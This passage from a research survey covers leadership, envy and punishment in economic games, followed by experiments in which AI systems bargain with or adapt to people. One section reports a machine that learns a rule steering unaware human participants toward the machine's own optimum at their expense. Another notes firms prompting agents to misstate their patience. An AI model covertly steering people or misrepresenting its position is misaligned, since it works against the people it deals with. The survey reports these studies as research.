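where only one of the two gaps can be positive at a time. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, interpret α as envy and β as guilt. Only envy matters for a follower who is behind.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the leader sells 12. If the follower sells 6, she earns 36, which is 36 less than the leader, so her utility is 36 − 18 = 18. If she sells 8, she earns 32, only 16 less than the leader, so her utility is 32 − 8 = 24. That is her highest possible utility, so she sells 8 and the leader earns 48 instead of 72.

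Lau and Leung work out the follower's reply to every quantity the leader might sell. If she feels no guilt, she gives the ordinary best reply when he sells 8 or less. If he sells between 8 and 24(1 + α)/(3 + 2α), she sells exactly as much as he does, which closes the gap between their profits. Above that range, closing the gap would cost her too much profit, so she sells 12 − *q*/(2 + 2α), where *q* is his quantity.

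A selfish leader who knows α can use these replies to find his best commitment:

| Follower's envy α | Leader sells | Follower sells | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 7 | 66 | 42 |
| Above 1/7 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

Once α, the weight the follower puts on envy, passes 1/7, the leader does best by selling the same quantity as in the simultaneous game, and the follower gets her full Nash payoff. He expects her to punish him if he sells more, so she never has to. Her envy makes her threat to refuse bad terms credible, which it otherwise wouldn't be when he moves first.

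In the laboratory, leaders didn't know which kind of follower they faced. Suppose some followers are selfish and the rest match any quantity a little above 8. Each extra unit above 8 initially gains the leader 4 against a selfish follower and loses him 8 against one who matches, so he should stay at 8 if more than a third of followers would match him. Lau and Leung estimate that about 39 percent of followers were envious, with an α of about 5.2, high enough to make them match quantities up to about 11. With that mix, most leaders would have earned more by selling 8 than by using their advantage. A leader who sold 10, for example, would earn about 58 on average, 6 less than by selling 8.

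The estimate of 39 percent is rough because the records no longer show which follower made which choice, so Lau and Leung had to treat every decision as if a different person had made it. Averaging over 40 articles, Nunnari and Pozzi put α at 0.467, well above 1/7, but about 40 percent of the estimates were zero or negative. Followers may also have been punishing greed rather than inequality. Lau and Leung suggest testing this by having a computer pick the leader's quantity at random, which would leave followers no greed to punish.

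Whether followers resist also depends on the actions available to them. Followers rarely resisted in Huck and Müller's experiment on noisy signals, where each player had only two actions. With the payoffs in Bagwell's example, resisting lowers the follower's payoff from 2 to 1 and the leader's from 5 to 3, so she resists only if α is above 1. She cannot punish the leader mildly at little loss to herself, as she could by selling one extra unit in a quantity game. Hildenbrand notes that the leadership prediction is nearly perfect in such two-action experiments, while an experiment with 20 actions per player gave results much like those of the 2001 study.

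### Groups and repeated meetings

Müller and Tan used the same payoff table with 324 students in Tilburg. Some played alone and others in groups of three, which discussed each decision in an online chat and had to agree unanimously. They played either one round or 15, with partners changing at random. The table shows the average results when followers saw the leader's quantity before choosing. For the 15-round games, the averages start from the third round.

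| | Leader sells | Follower sells | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, simultaneous | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Theory, one firm leads | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Individuals, one round | 9.11 | 8.11 | 59.78 | 53.89 |
| Groups, one round | 9.33 | 7.67 | 62.00 | 54.33 |
| Individuals, 15 rounds | 10.37 | 7.77 | 57.59 | 43.32 |
| Groups, 15 rounds | 8.41 | 7.99 | 60.54 | 59.23 |

In every case, followers earned more than theory predicts but less than the 64 they should get without a leader. Leaders also earned less than 64. The guarantee that commitment doesn't hurt the leader assumes that the follower plays her best reply, and many followers didn't.

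Earlier experiments had often found groups more selfish than individuals. Müller and Tan found no significant difference in single rounds, though they had only nine pairs of individuals and six pairs of groups. Over 15 rounds, group leaders took significantly less than individual leaders, and group followers rewarded restraint and punished greed more strongly than individual followers did.

Müller and Tan suggest that this is because some punishers are strategic. In a version where followers wrote down a reply to every possible quantity, about 7 of the 18 individual followers nearly always gave best replies. At least two others punished high quantities in round 14 but switched to best replies in round 15, when they had no future leaders to influence. A strategic group member has no reason to punish in a single round and may talk the others out of it, but argues for punishment in a longer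 game. Punishing could benefit followers even though their partners changed, because each follower met the same three leaders repeatedly.

Pairs that stay together have more reason to cooperate. In the 2001 experiment, fixed pairs competed less intensely than changing ones, whether or not one firm led.

Resistance from followers may also explain why so many participants chose to wait in the timing experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann. Hildenbrand reports that when one firm did lead, both it and its follower earned less than firms that moved simultaneously. Another experiment, by Fonseca, Huck and Normann, tested van Damme and Hurkens's prediction that the firm with lower costs will lead. The low-cost firm led in 31 percent of rounds and the high-cost firm in 18 percent. Whichever firm committed first usually sold about its Nash quantity, so it gained little from leading.

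### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, theory gives a selfish responder nothing or next to nothing. A 2004 meta-analysis of 75 results by Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. In *Ultimatum game*, Tisserand found an average offer of 42.3 percent in 97 results published between 1983 and 2012.

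*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2025) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with different partners. As responders gained experience, they became more likely to accept high offers but also more likely to reject low ones, so inexperience doesn't explain the rejections.

Envy explains why a responder might reject a positive offer. If she accepts *x* dollars out of 10, the proposer is 10 − 2*x* ahead, so her utility is *x* − α(10 − 2*x*), where α measures how much she dislikes being behind. Her utility from rejecting is zero. Cochard and Flage (2023) show in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that the smallest share she will accept is α/(1 + 2α). That is a quarter of the money if α is 0.5 and a third if α is 1, and it is always less than half.

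Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. A selfish proposer with $10 who faces a random responder from this population can expect:

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $3.33 | 90% | $6.00 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 |

In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, a selfish proposer in the ultimatum game should offer a third of the money. This is fairly close to what people do, but Fehr and Schmidt chose the percentages of people with each degree of inequality aversion to fit earlier ultimatum experiments, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

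Some proposers would share even if the responder couldn't refuse. In the dictator game, where the responder must accept any offer, people give away 28.3 percent on average, according to an earlier meta-analysis that Cochard and Flage cite. A rough comparison with the average offer of 40 percent in the ultimatum game suggests that generosity accounts for more of that offer than fear of rejection does.

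Responders are harder to satisfy when the two players divide a loss. In a typical experiment, each player starts with $10, and the proposer suggests how to split a $10 loss. If the responder refuses, both lose their $10. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of loss sharing and found that responders demanded significantly more than they did when dividing a gain.

### When following is the better role

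An envious follower has less to object to when firms compete on price, because she gains from leadership and earns more than the leader. Dorothea Kübler and Wieland Müller tested this in Berlin with 120 students over 15 rounds. Under their payoff table, the predicted profit was 53 for each firm in the simultaneous game. If one firm led, it was 58 for the leader and 68 for the follower. The follower should therefore get three quarters of the surplus.

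Kübler and Müller (2001), in *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, found that leaders charged more than firms in the simultaneous game, as predicted. Followers did not raise their prices on average, although theory predicted that they would. They earned more than firms in the simultaneous game, while leaders earned no more, so followers got all the benefit of leadership instead of the predicted three quarters.

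Hildenbrand considers these results much closer to theory than those for quantities. By the last five rounds, median prices matched the prediction when players changed partners. Inequality aversion would explain the contrast, but when he wrote his survey, only this experiment had compared simultaneous and sequential price setting in this kind of market. In *Sequential Price Setting*, Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023) later tested a different model, which predicts that setting prices in turn raises them to the monopoly level. Their data broadly supported it, although some players kept setting low prices.

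### People against extortion programs

Press and Dyson's theory of extortion predicts that a follower who wants to maximize her payoff will give in and cooperate. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing that the opponent was a program. The game used the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma at 10 cents a point, so mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents a round and mutual defection paid 10.

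Two programs were extortionate. The strong one kept its gain over mutual defection at about three times the student's, and the mild one at about one and a half times. The other two were generous. They started by cooperating, always cooperated after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperated after a defection. When the pair fell short of full cooperation, the program took most of the loss.

| Program | Program earned per round | Student earned per round | Student cooperated |
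|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 | €0.128 | 30% |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 | €0.165 | 40% |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | €0.260 | 65% |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 | €0.280 | 70% |

Both extortionate programs earned more than their partners, but less than the generous programs, which earned less than their own partners. As in the earlier example, strong extortion would earn about €0.373 a round against a player who always cooperated and leave that player €0.191. The students who faced it did not cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings by about 6 cents a round and the program's by about 18 cents.

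Students facing the extortionate programs may not have had time to learn that cooperation paid. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. Their incentives were often weaker. Cooperating 10 percentage points more often was associated with earning 1.1 cents more per round against strong extortion, but only 0.6 cents more against strong generosity. Yet cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortionate ones rose only from 30 to 40 percent, a change that was not statistically significant.

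### Does the follower have to see the split?

An envious follower's response depends on what she believes the leader gets. Suppose a responder with α = 0.5 is offered $2. If she knows the proposer is dividing $10, her utility from accepting is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she refuses. If she believes he is dividing $4, the split looks equal and she accepts. A proposer who can hide the total can therefore keep most of it.

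The extortion experiment suggests that some resistance requires less information. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion is hard to detect, because no single move is obviously unfair and the inequality builds up over many rounds. But the students could see whether the program had just cooperated, and they cooperated 81 percent of the time after it did and 22 percent of the time after it defected. Someone who responds this way will cooperate less with an extortionate program, even if she never compares their earnings.

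More than half of the students said equality had affected their decisions, so some probably made the comparison. But students who noticed the inequality didn't always resist it. Four students cooperated in all of the last ten rounds against an extortionate program, and most of them realized their partner was somewhat more selfish than they were. They said they were trying to establish mutual cooperation.

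None of these experiments varied how much followers knew about the leader's payoff, so they can't show how much followers would resist if the split were hidden. Reciprocity should still restrain a leader whose greed shows in his actions, as when he defects or floods the market. But it wouldn't protect the responder offered $2, who couldn't tell a stingy share of a large pie from a fair share of a small one.

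## What do experiments with AI on one side show about who gets the surplus?

The extortion programs in the last section kept the same rule for all 60 rounds. A machine can also adjust while a person is adjusting to it, and then it isn't obvious which is leading. Researchers at the University of Washington have studied this directly. Most other experiments with AI involve bargaining, where neither side can commit to much, so they mainly show how well AI negotiates and how people treat it.

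### A game against a hidden machine

Chasnov and colleagues recruited people online for three experiments, with 20 different participants in each. A participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number *h* between −1 and 1, while a machine chose a number *m*. She saw a bar whose height showed her current cost, and her instructions were to keep it as small as possible. She never saw *m* or the machine's cost. The two costs were

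person: ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine: ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The person does best when *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine does best when both are 0. Chasnov and colleagues list the actions at each equilibrium, and the formulas then give the costs. The third row is an extra calculation for a machine that commits to a single number.

| Outcome | *h*, *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
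|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with an action | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine leads with a rule | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### The side that adapts faster becomes the follower

In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting *m* in the direction that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each speed, in random order.

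At the slowest speed, the machine held *m* fixed at −0.2, its Nash action, and the person's best reply to that is also −0.2. At the fastest speed, it replied instantly. Its best reply to any *h* is *m* = *h*, so it copied her. Her cost was then 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. This made her the leader, although nobody had told her so, and she could find the lowest cost just by noticing which direction made the bar shrink.

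At the slowest speed, people's actions were statistically distinguishable from the human-led outcome but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest speed, they were distinguishable from the Nash equilibrium but not from the human-led outcome. In theory, moving from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's at 0.020, so the person gets the whole surplus. The retailers with fast pricing software did better as followers because a follower gains when firms compete on price.

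A slow machine has the leader's position but doesn't automatically benefit from it. This one gained nothing because it held the Nash action. If it had held *m* at −0.08 instead, its cost would have fallen to 0.016 and the person's to 0.108.

### A display that makes it harder to lead

A leader has to consider how the other side will react, and some information distracts from that. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the speed experiment in a similar game with two kinds of display, using 30 people for each version. One display was a circle that grew with the person's current cost, much like the bar. The other was a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what the person's cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same.

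With the circle, faster machines again moved people from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome. People's costs fell while the machine's stayed about the same. With the grid, people ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium.

The earlier game suggests why. Suppose the machine copies the person instantly and she is at 0.2, her best position as leader. If *m* stayed at 0.2, her cost would fall as *h* fell, so a grid would show her lower costs to the left. But when she moves left, *m* moves left too, and her cost rises. The grid keeps showing lower costs to the left until she reaches −0.2, where her cost is 0.144 instead of 0.080. The grid is accurate at every moment, but it leaves out the machine's reply, which is the only source of her advantage as leader.

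### A machine that learns to lead

In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine tried to take the person's reactions into account. It followed a rule that set *m* equal to a slope times *h* plus a constant. Trials came in pairs that differed only in the constant, and the machine used the change in the person's behavior within each pair to estimate how strongly she reacted to *m*. It then adopted the rule that would be best for it if she kept reacting that way.

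She didn't, because she adapted to each new rule. In theory, repeating this leads to a point where each side's estimate of the other's reactions is correct. The person's cost there is about 0.060, less than when she leads, and the machine's is about 0.043, more than twice its Nash cost. The machine's final rule has a slope of 1.35, so *m* moves more than one for one with *h*, which lets her pull *m* toward the value she prefers. Over ten rounds of adjustment, the slopes moved significantly in the predicted direction, but the change in the actions was not statistically significant. Predicting the follower's reactions therefore isn't enough to lead her, because the machine was still choosing its best reply to how she behaved, without accounting for how she would behave under a different rule.

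The third machine searched for the answer to that question by trial and error. It tried two slightly different slopes in a pair of trials, compared its own costs, and moved the slope toward the one with the lower cost. Its rule always passed through the point where its own cost is lowest, which is where *h* and *m* are both 0, so the rule was *m* = *Lh*, with slope *L*. It began with *L* = 1, which makes the person the leader.

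The best slope for the machine is 5/11. At this slope, if the person moves slightly to the right from 0, her cost rises directly by 2/15 per unit, but *m* also rises by 5/11 per unit, which lowers her cost by 22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15. The two effects cancel, so she can't improve on choosing 0, where her cost is 0.096 under any rule of this form. With a slope of 1, she could lower her cost to 0.080 by moving to 0.2.

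People moved significantly from the human-led outcome toward the point where the machine's cost is lowest. By the end, the machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum, though the slope of its rule had not quite reached 5/11. The experiment showed that a machine can use its own results to find a rule that steers the follower, without estimating her costs, while she simply does the best she can.

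When the machine reaches its optimum, the human's cost is 0.096, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, where neither player leads. She gains 0.048 and the machine gains 0.020, so she gets 71 percent of the surplus if we count both costs in the same unit. She also does better than she would if the machine committed to a single number. Chasnov and colleagues describe the machine as reaching its optimum at the human's expense, which is true relative to the human-led outcome, where her cost is 0.080.

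This result depends on the cost functions the researchers chose. The machine steers toward the point where its own cost is lowest, whatever her cost is there. If that point had been *h* = *m* = −0.5, for example, a linear rule could have led her there too, and her cost would have been 0.276.

The participants received a flat payment of $2 and couldn't see how well the machine was doing. The experiment therefore shows that people optimize well against a machine's rule, but not whether they would accept the split if they knew about it. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who also reasoned about rules could reduce the machine's advantage, and that the machine could then reason one level higher, but they didn't observe this.

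### Using a rule to help the follower

The same kind of commitment can work in the person's favor. Isa (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, describes a helper that observes a person's actions but not her costs. For example, an exoskeleton that assists her walking can measure her movements but not her effort.

The helper commits to a straight-line rule for a while and lets the person adapt. It then commits to a new rule that passes through the point they have reached. The person can always stay at that point, so if she minimizes her cost exactly, no new rule can leave her worse off. Isa proves that the expected gap between her cost and the lowest possible cost shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each new rule, provided that her cost is smooth and has no false low points where she could get stuck, and that the rules point in useful directions often enough. If she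 adapts with random errors, part of the gap remains.

In the earlier game, such a helper could start at the Nash equilibrium and commit to *m* = *h*. The person would move to 0.2, and her cost would fall from 0.144 to 0.080. A second rule with a slope of −5 through that point would let her reach her favorite outcome, where her cost is zero. The helper wouldn't know the right slope, so it would have to try many.

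Both this helper and the machine that steered people to its own optimum commit to straight-line rules without access to the person's costs. The helper's line always passes through the last point the person chose, while the other machine's line passes through that machine's optimum.

### Do people punish a greedy AI?

When people bargain, they see the proposed split and can refuse it. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants in Osaka divide 100 points, either with each other or with the language model GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer. The second player could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first player could refuse that and make a final offer. Each round of delay multiplied the first player's payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

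In theory, a selfish first player gets 84 points. He could demand all 100 in the last round, which would be worth 60 to him in the second round (100 × 0.6). The second player would therefore have to offer him 60 in that round, and the 40 she kept would be worth only 16 to her at the start. So he offers her 16 immediately and she accepts.

The experiment had three versions. In one, two people bargained. In another, a person bargained with the AI, and the AI's points went to nobody. In the third, the AI's points could determine another participant's pay.

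| | Two people | AI earns for nobody | AI may earn for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer made by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People who accepted first offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| First player's share of the payoffs | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

First players got far less than 84 percent in every version, but they got more when one side was an AI. People offered the AI less than they offered each other, and they didn't offer significantly more when its points could go to a person.

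We can't attribute the first player's advantage to leadership alone, because he was also more patient and could make the last offer. In theory, swapping the two delay factors would give him 64 points instead of 84. He also couldn't commit to his first offer as final, since the other player could always reply with one of her own.

At first, responders were no more likely to accept a low offer from the AI than from a person, but in the last five of the ten rounds they were significantly more likely to. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI. They almost never refused a low offer when the AI's points could go to someone else, presumably because refusing could hurt that person. An AI that bargains for a company also earns money for people, so responders may rarely refuse its low offers, though participants may care more about a fellow student than about shareholders.

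Of the AI's 260 first offers, 253 gave the other player exactly 40 of the 100 points. People who accept 40 might still reject 16, so the AI barely tested how little people would accept.

Other evidence on punishment is mixed. According to Fu and colleagues, Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected unfavorable ultimatum offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people, while Ozkes and colleagues found no strong difference between human and algorithmic opponents. So we can't safely assume either that people will tolerate an AI that claims too much of the surplus or that they will resist it.

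The AI itself lost points by refusing some low offers. When nobody received its earnings, it turned down 20 first offers, and in every case it would have done better to accept. It then proposed to keep 42 points on average, worth about 17 after the delay. An AI that does this protects its share as envious followers did in the quantity market, whether or not its designers intended that.

### One conversation before playing

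People can rely on an AI even if it can't commit. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Mutual cooperation gave each player 30 a round, and mutual defection gave each 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, and everyone played seven games.

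| Partner and chat | Participants cooperated | Both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |

When two people chatted before every round, both cooperated 69 percent of the time, so people did at least as well with the AI as with each other. Location could explain part of the effect of chat, because the participants who couldn't chat played at a different university from those who chatted with the AI. But Anwar and Georgalos used the same software and procedures at both universities and don't expect location to matter. The gap of 35 percentage points is also large.

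Neither side could commit, because both chose simultaneously in each round and nothing said in the chat was binding. But the AI was predictable. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Tit-for-tat described the AI's behavior better than any other strategy that Anwar and Georgalos considered.

Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, a person who always cooperates earns 150 over five rounds, the average game length, while one who always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Yet an estimated 40 percent of participants always defected without chat, compared with almost nobody after a conversation. The AI behaved much the same way in both cases, but participants without chat had no way to know in advance that it would.

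This fits the earlier point that a rule works only if the follower knows it. The AI had in effect been following a good rule all along, and chatting beforehand helped people trust it. Chat may also have helped in other ways, such as by getting people to make promises. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish.

The surplus was divided almost equally here because the AI's habits were cooperative. If it had instead explained an extortionate rule and followed it just as reliably, a purely selfish person would have cooperated sooner than the students who faced extortion without any explanation. Envious people might have refused sooner, because they would have known from the explanation how unequal the split was going to be.

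### Bargaining skill is different from leadership

AI can also win a larger share by negotiating well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a program written for the task. Players in groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. On each turn one player proposed a trade, such as three red chips for two green ones, and the other two could only accept or refuse. Each turn was therefore like an ultimatum game, with the proposer as leader.

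The special program estimated what the chips were worth to the other players and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The other players often refused, but groups of these programs still achieved 74 to 80 percent of the highest possible total gain. In the three-color version, groups of people achieved 59 percent and groups of GPT-4o agents 62 percent.

The people and the language models reached that result differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other models usually accepted. As leaders, then, the language models left much of the gain to their followers. But Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so we don't know how much a person or the special program would have taken from these models. The language models were also from 2024, so their generous offers are weak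 evidence about what current models would do.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put stronger and weaker models on opposite sides of real trades. In December 2025, 69 employees told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents posted listings and haggled with one another over the employees' belongings, and the employees couldn't step in. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from one run. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

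On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

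To turn these prices into shares of a surplus, we'd need to know what each item was worth to its buyer and seller. If the seller of a $20 item would have accepted $10 and the buyer would have paid $30, an extra $2.68 moves about 13 percent of the surplus from buyer to seller. If they had valued it at $18 and $22, the same $2.68 would be two thirds of the surplus.

People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 those from the Haiku run, which could easily be due to chance. So even people who can see the price may not resist a bad split if they don't know what a better agent would have got.

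Project Deal measures bargaining ability, not commitment. Every agent could change its offer at any time, and no employee could intervene. The stronger model got better prices without any power to move first or bind itself. A stronger model might add to a leader's advantage if it bargains for the leader, or partly cancel that advantage if it bargains for the follower.

### Setting an agent's patience

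People who delegate bargaining to an AI can still make a kind of commitment through the instructions they give it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with no human participants. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

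The prompts gave each agent a patience factor, the fraction of its payoff that would remain after each extra round. For an agent with a factor of 0.4, getting 90 in the next round is worth 36 now, so it should accept 37 now. An agent with a factor of 0.9 should refuse 37 now if it can get 42 in the next round.

When the three companies' best models faced one another, the buyer got 80.6 percent of the surplus if the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 46.1 percent. Theory predicts a bigger swing, from 91.4 to 13.1 percent, so the models compromised more than they had to. Across the main experiment, patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experimental conditions explained. The models' capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer accounted for the rest. Making the first offer mattered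 very little when the other side could make a counteroffer.

A patience setting works like a commitment to a rule for answering offers, because the firm fixes it before the talks begin, the other agent knows it, and the firm's own agent follows it throughout. A round between two language models takes seconds, so the firm can make its agent more or less patient than the firm itself is. A more patient agent turns down offers that the firm might have accepted, so the other side has to offer more.

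This requires the other side to know the setting and believe it. In the experiment, both agents' prompts stated both factors as facts. In a real negotiation, a supplier would have only the buyer's word for the contents of its prompt, and every buyer would like to seem patient. To be believed, a firm might have to publish its agent's instructions in a form that others could check, or use the same agent so often that its habits became known.

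Liang and Xu also asked whether a firm should tell its agent the truth about its cost of delay. They held the other side's discount factor at 0.9 and set the firm's own agent's to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most on average when the prompt overstated their patience, but for buyers whose true factor was 0.9, five of the nine earned more when the prompt understated it. One likely reason is that patient agents can win a larger share of the surplus but bargain for longer, which shrinks it. Negotiations took 3.39 rounds on average when both factors were 0.9, but 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9.

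The choice of model mattered too, but the more capable model didn't always get a larger share of the surplus. Replacing an OpenAI buyer's model with a smaller one from the same company cut the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent, which agrees with Project Deal. But Alibaba's best model kept 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to its rivals' best models, while Google's kept 48 percent. A firm that picks its agent by general ability could therefore end up with a poor bargainer.

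Only one side in these tests adjusted its patience setting in its own favor. If both firms told their agents to be very patient, neither would have an advantage, and the talks would probably take longer. Two firms in the quantity market face a similar problem if both commit to the leader's output.
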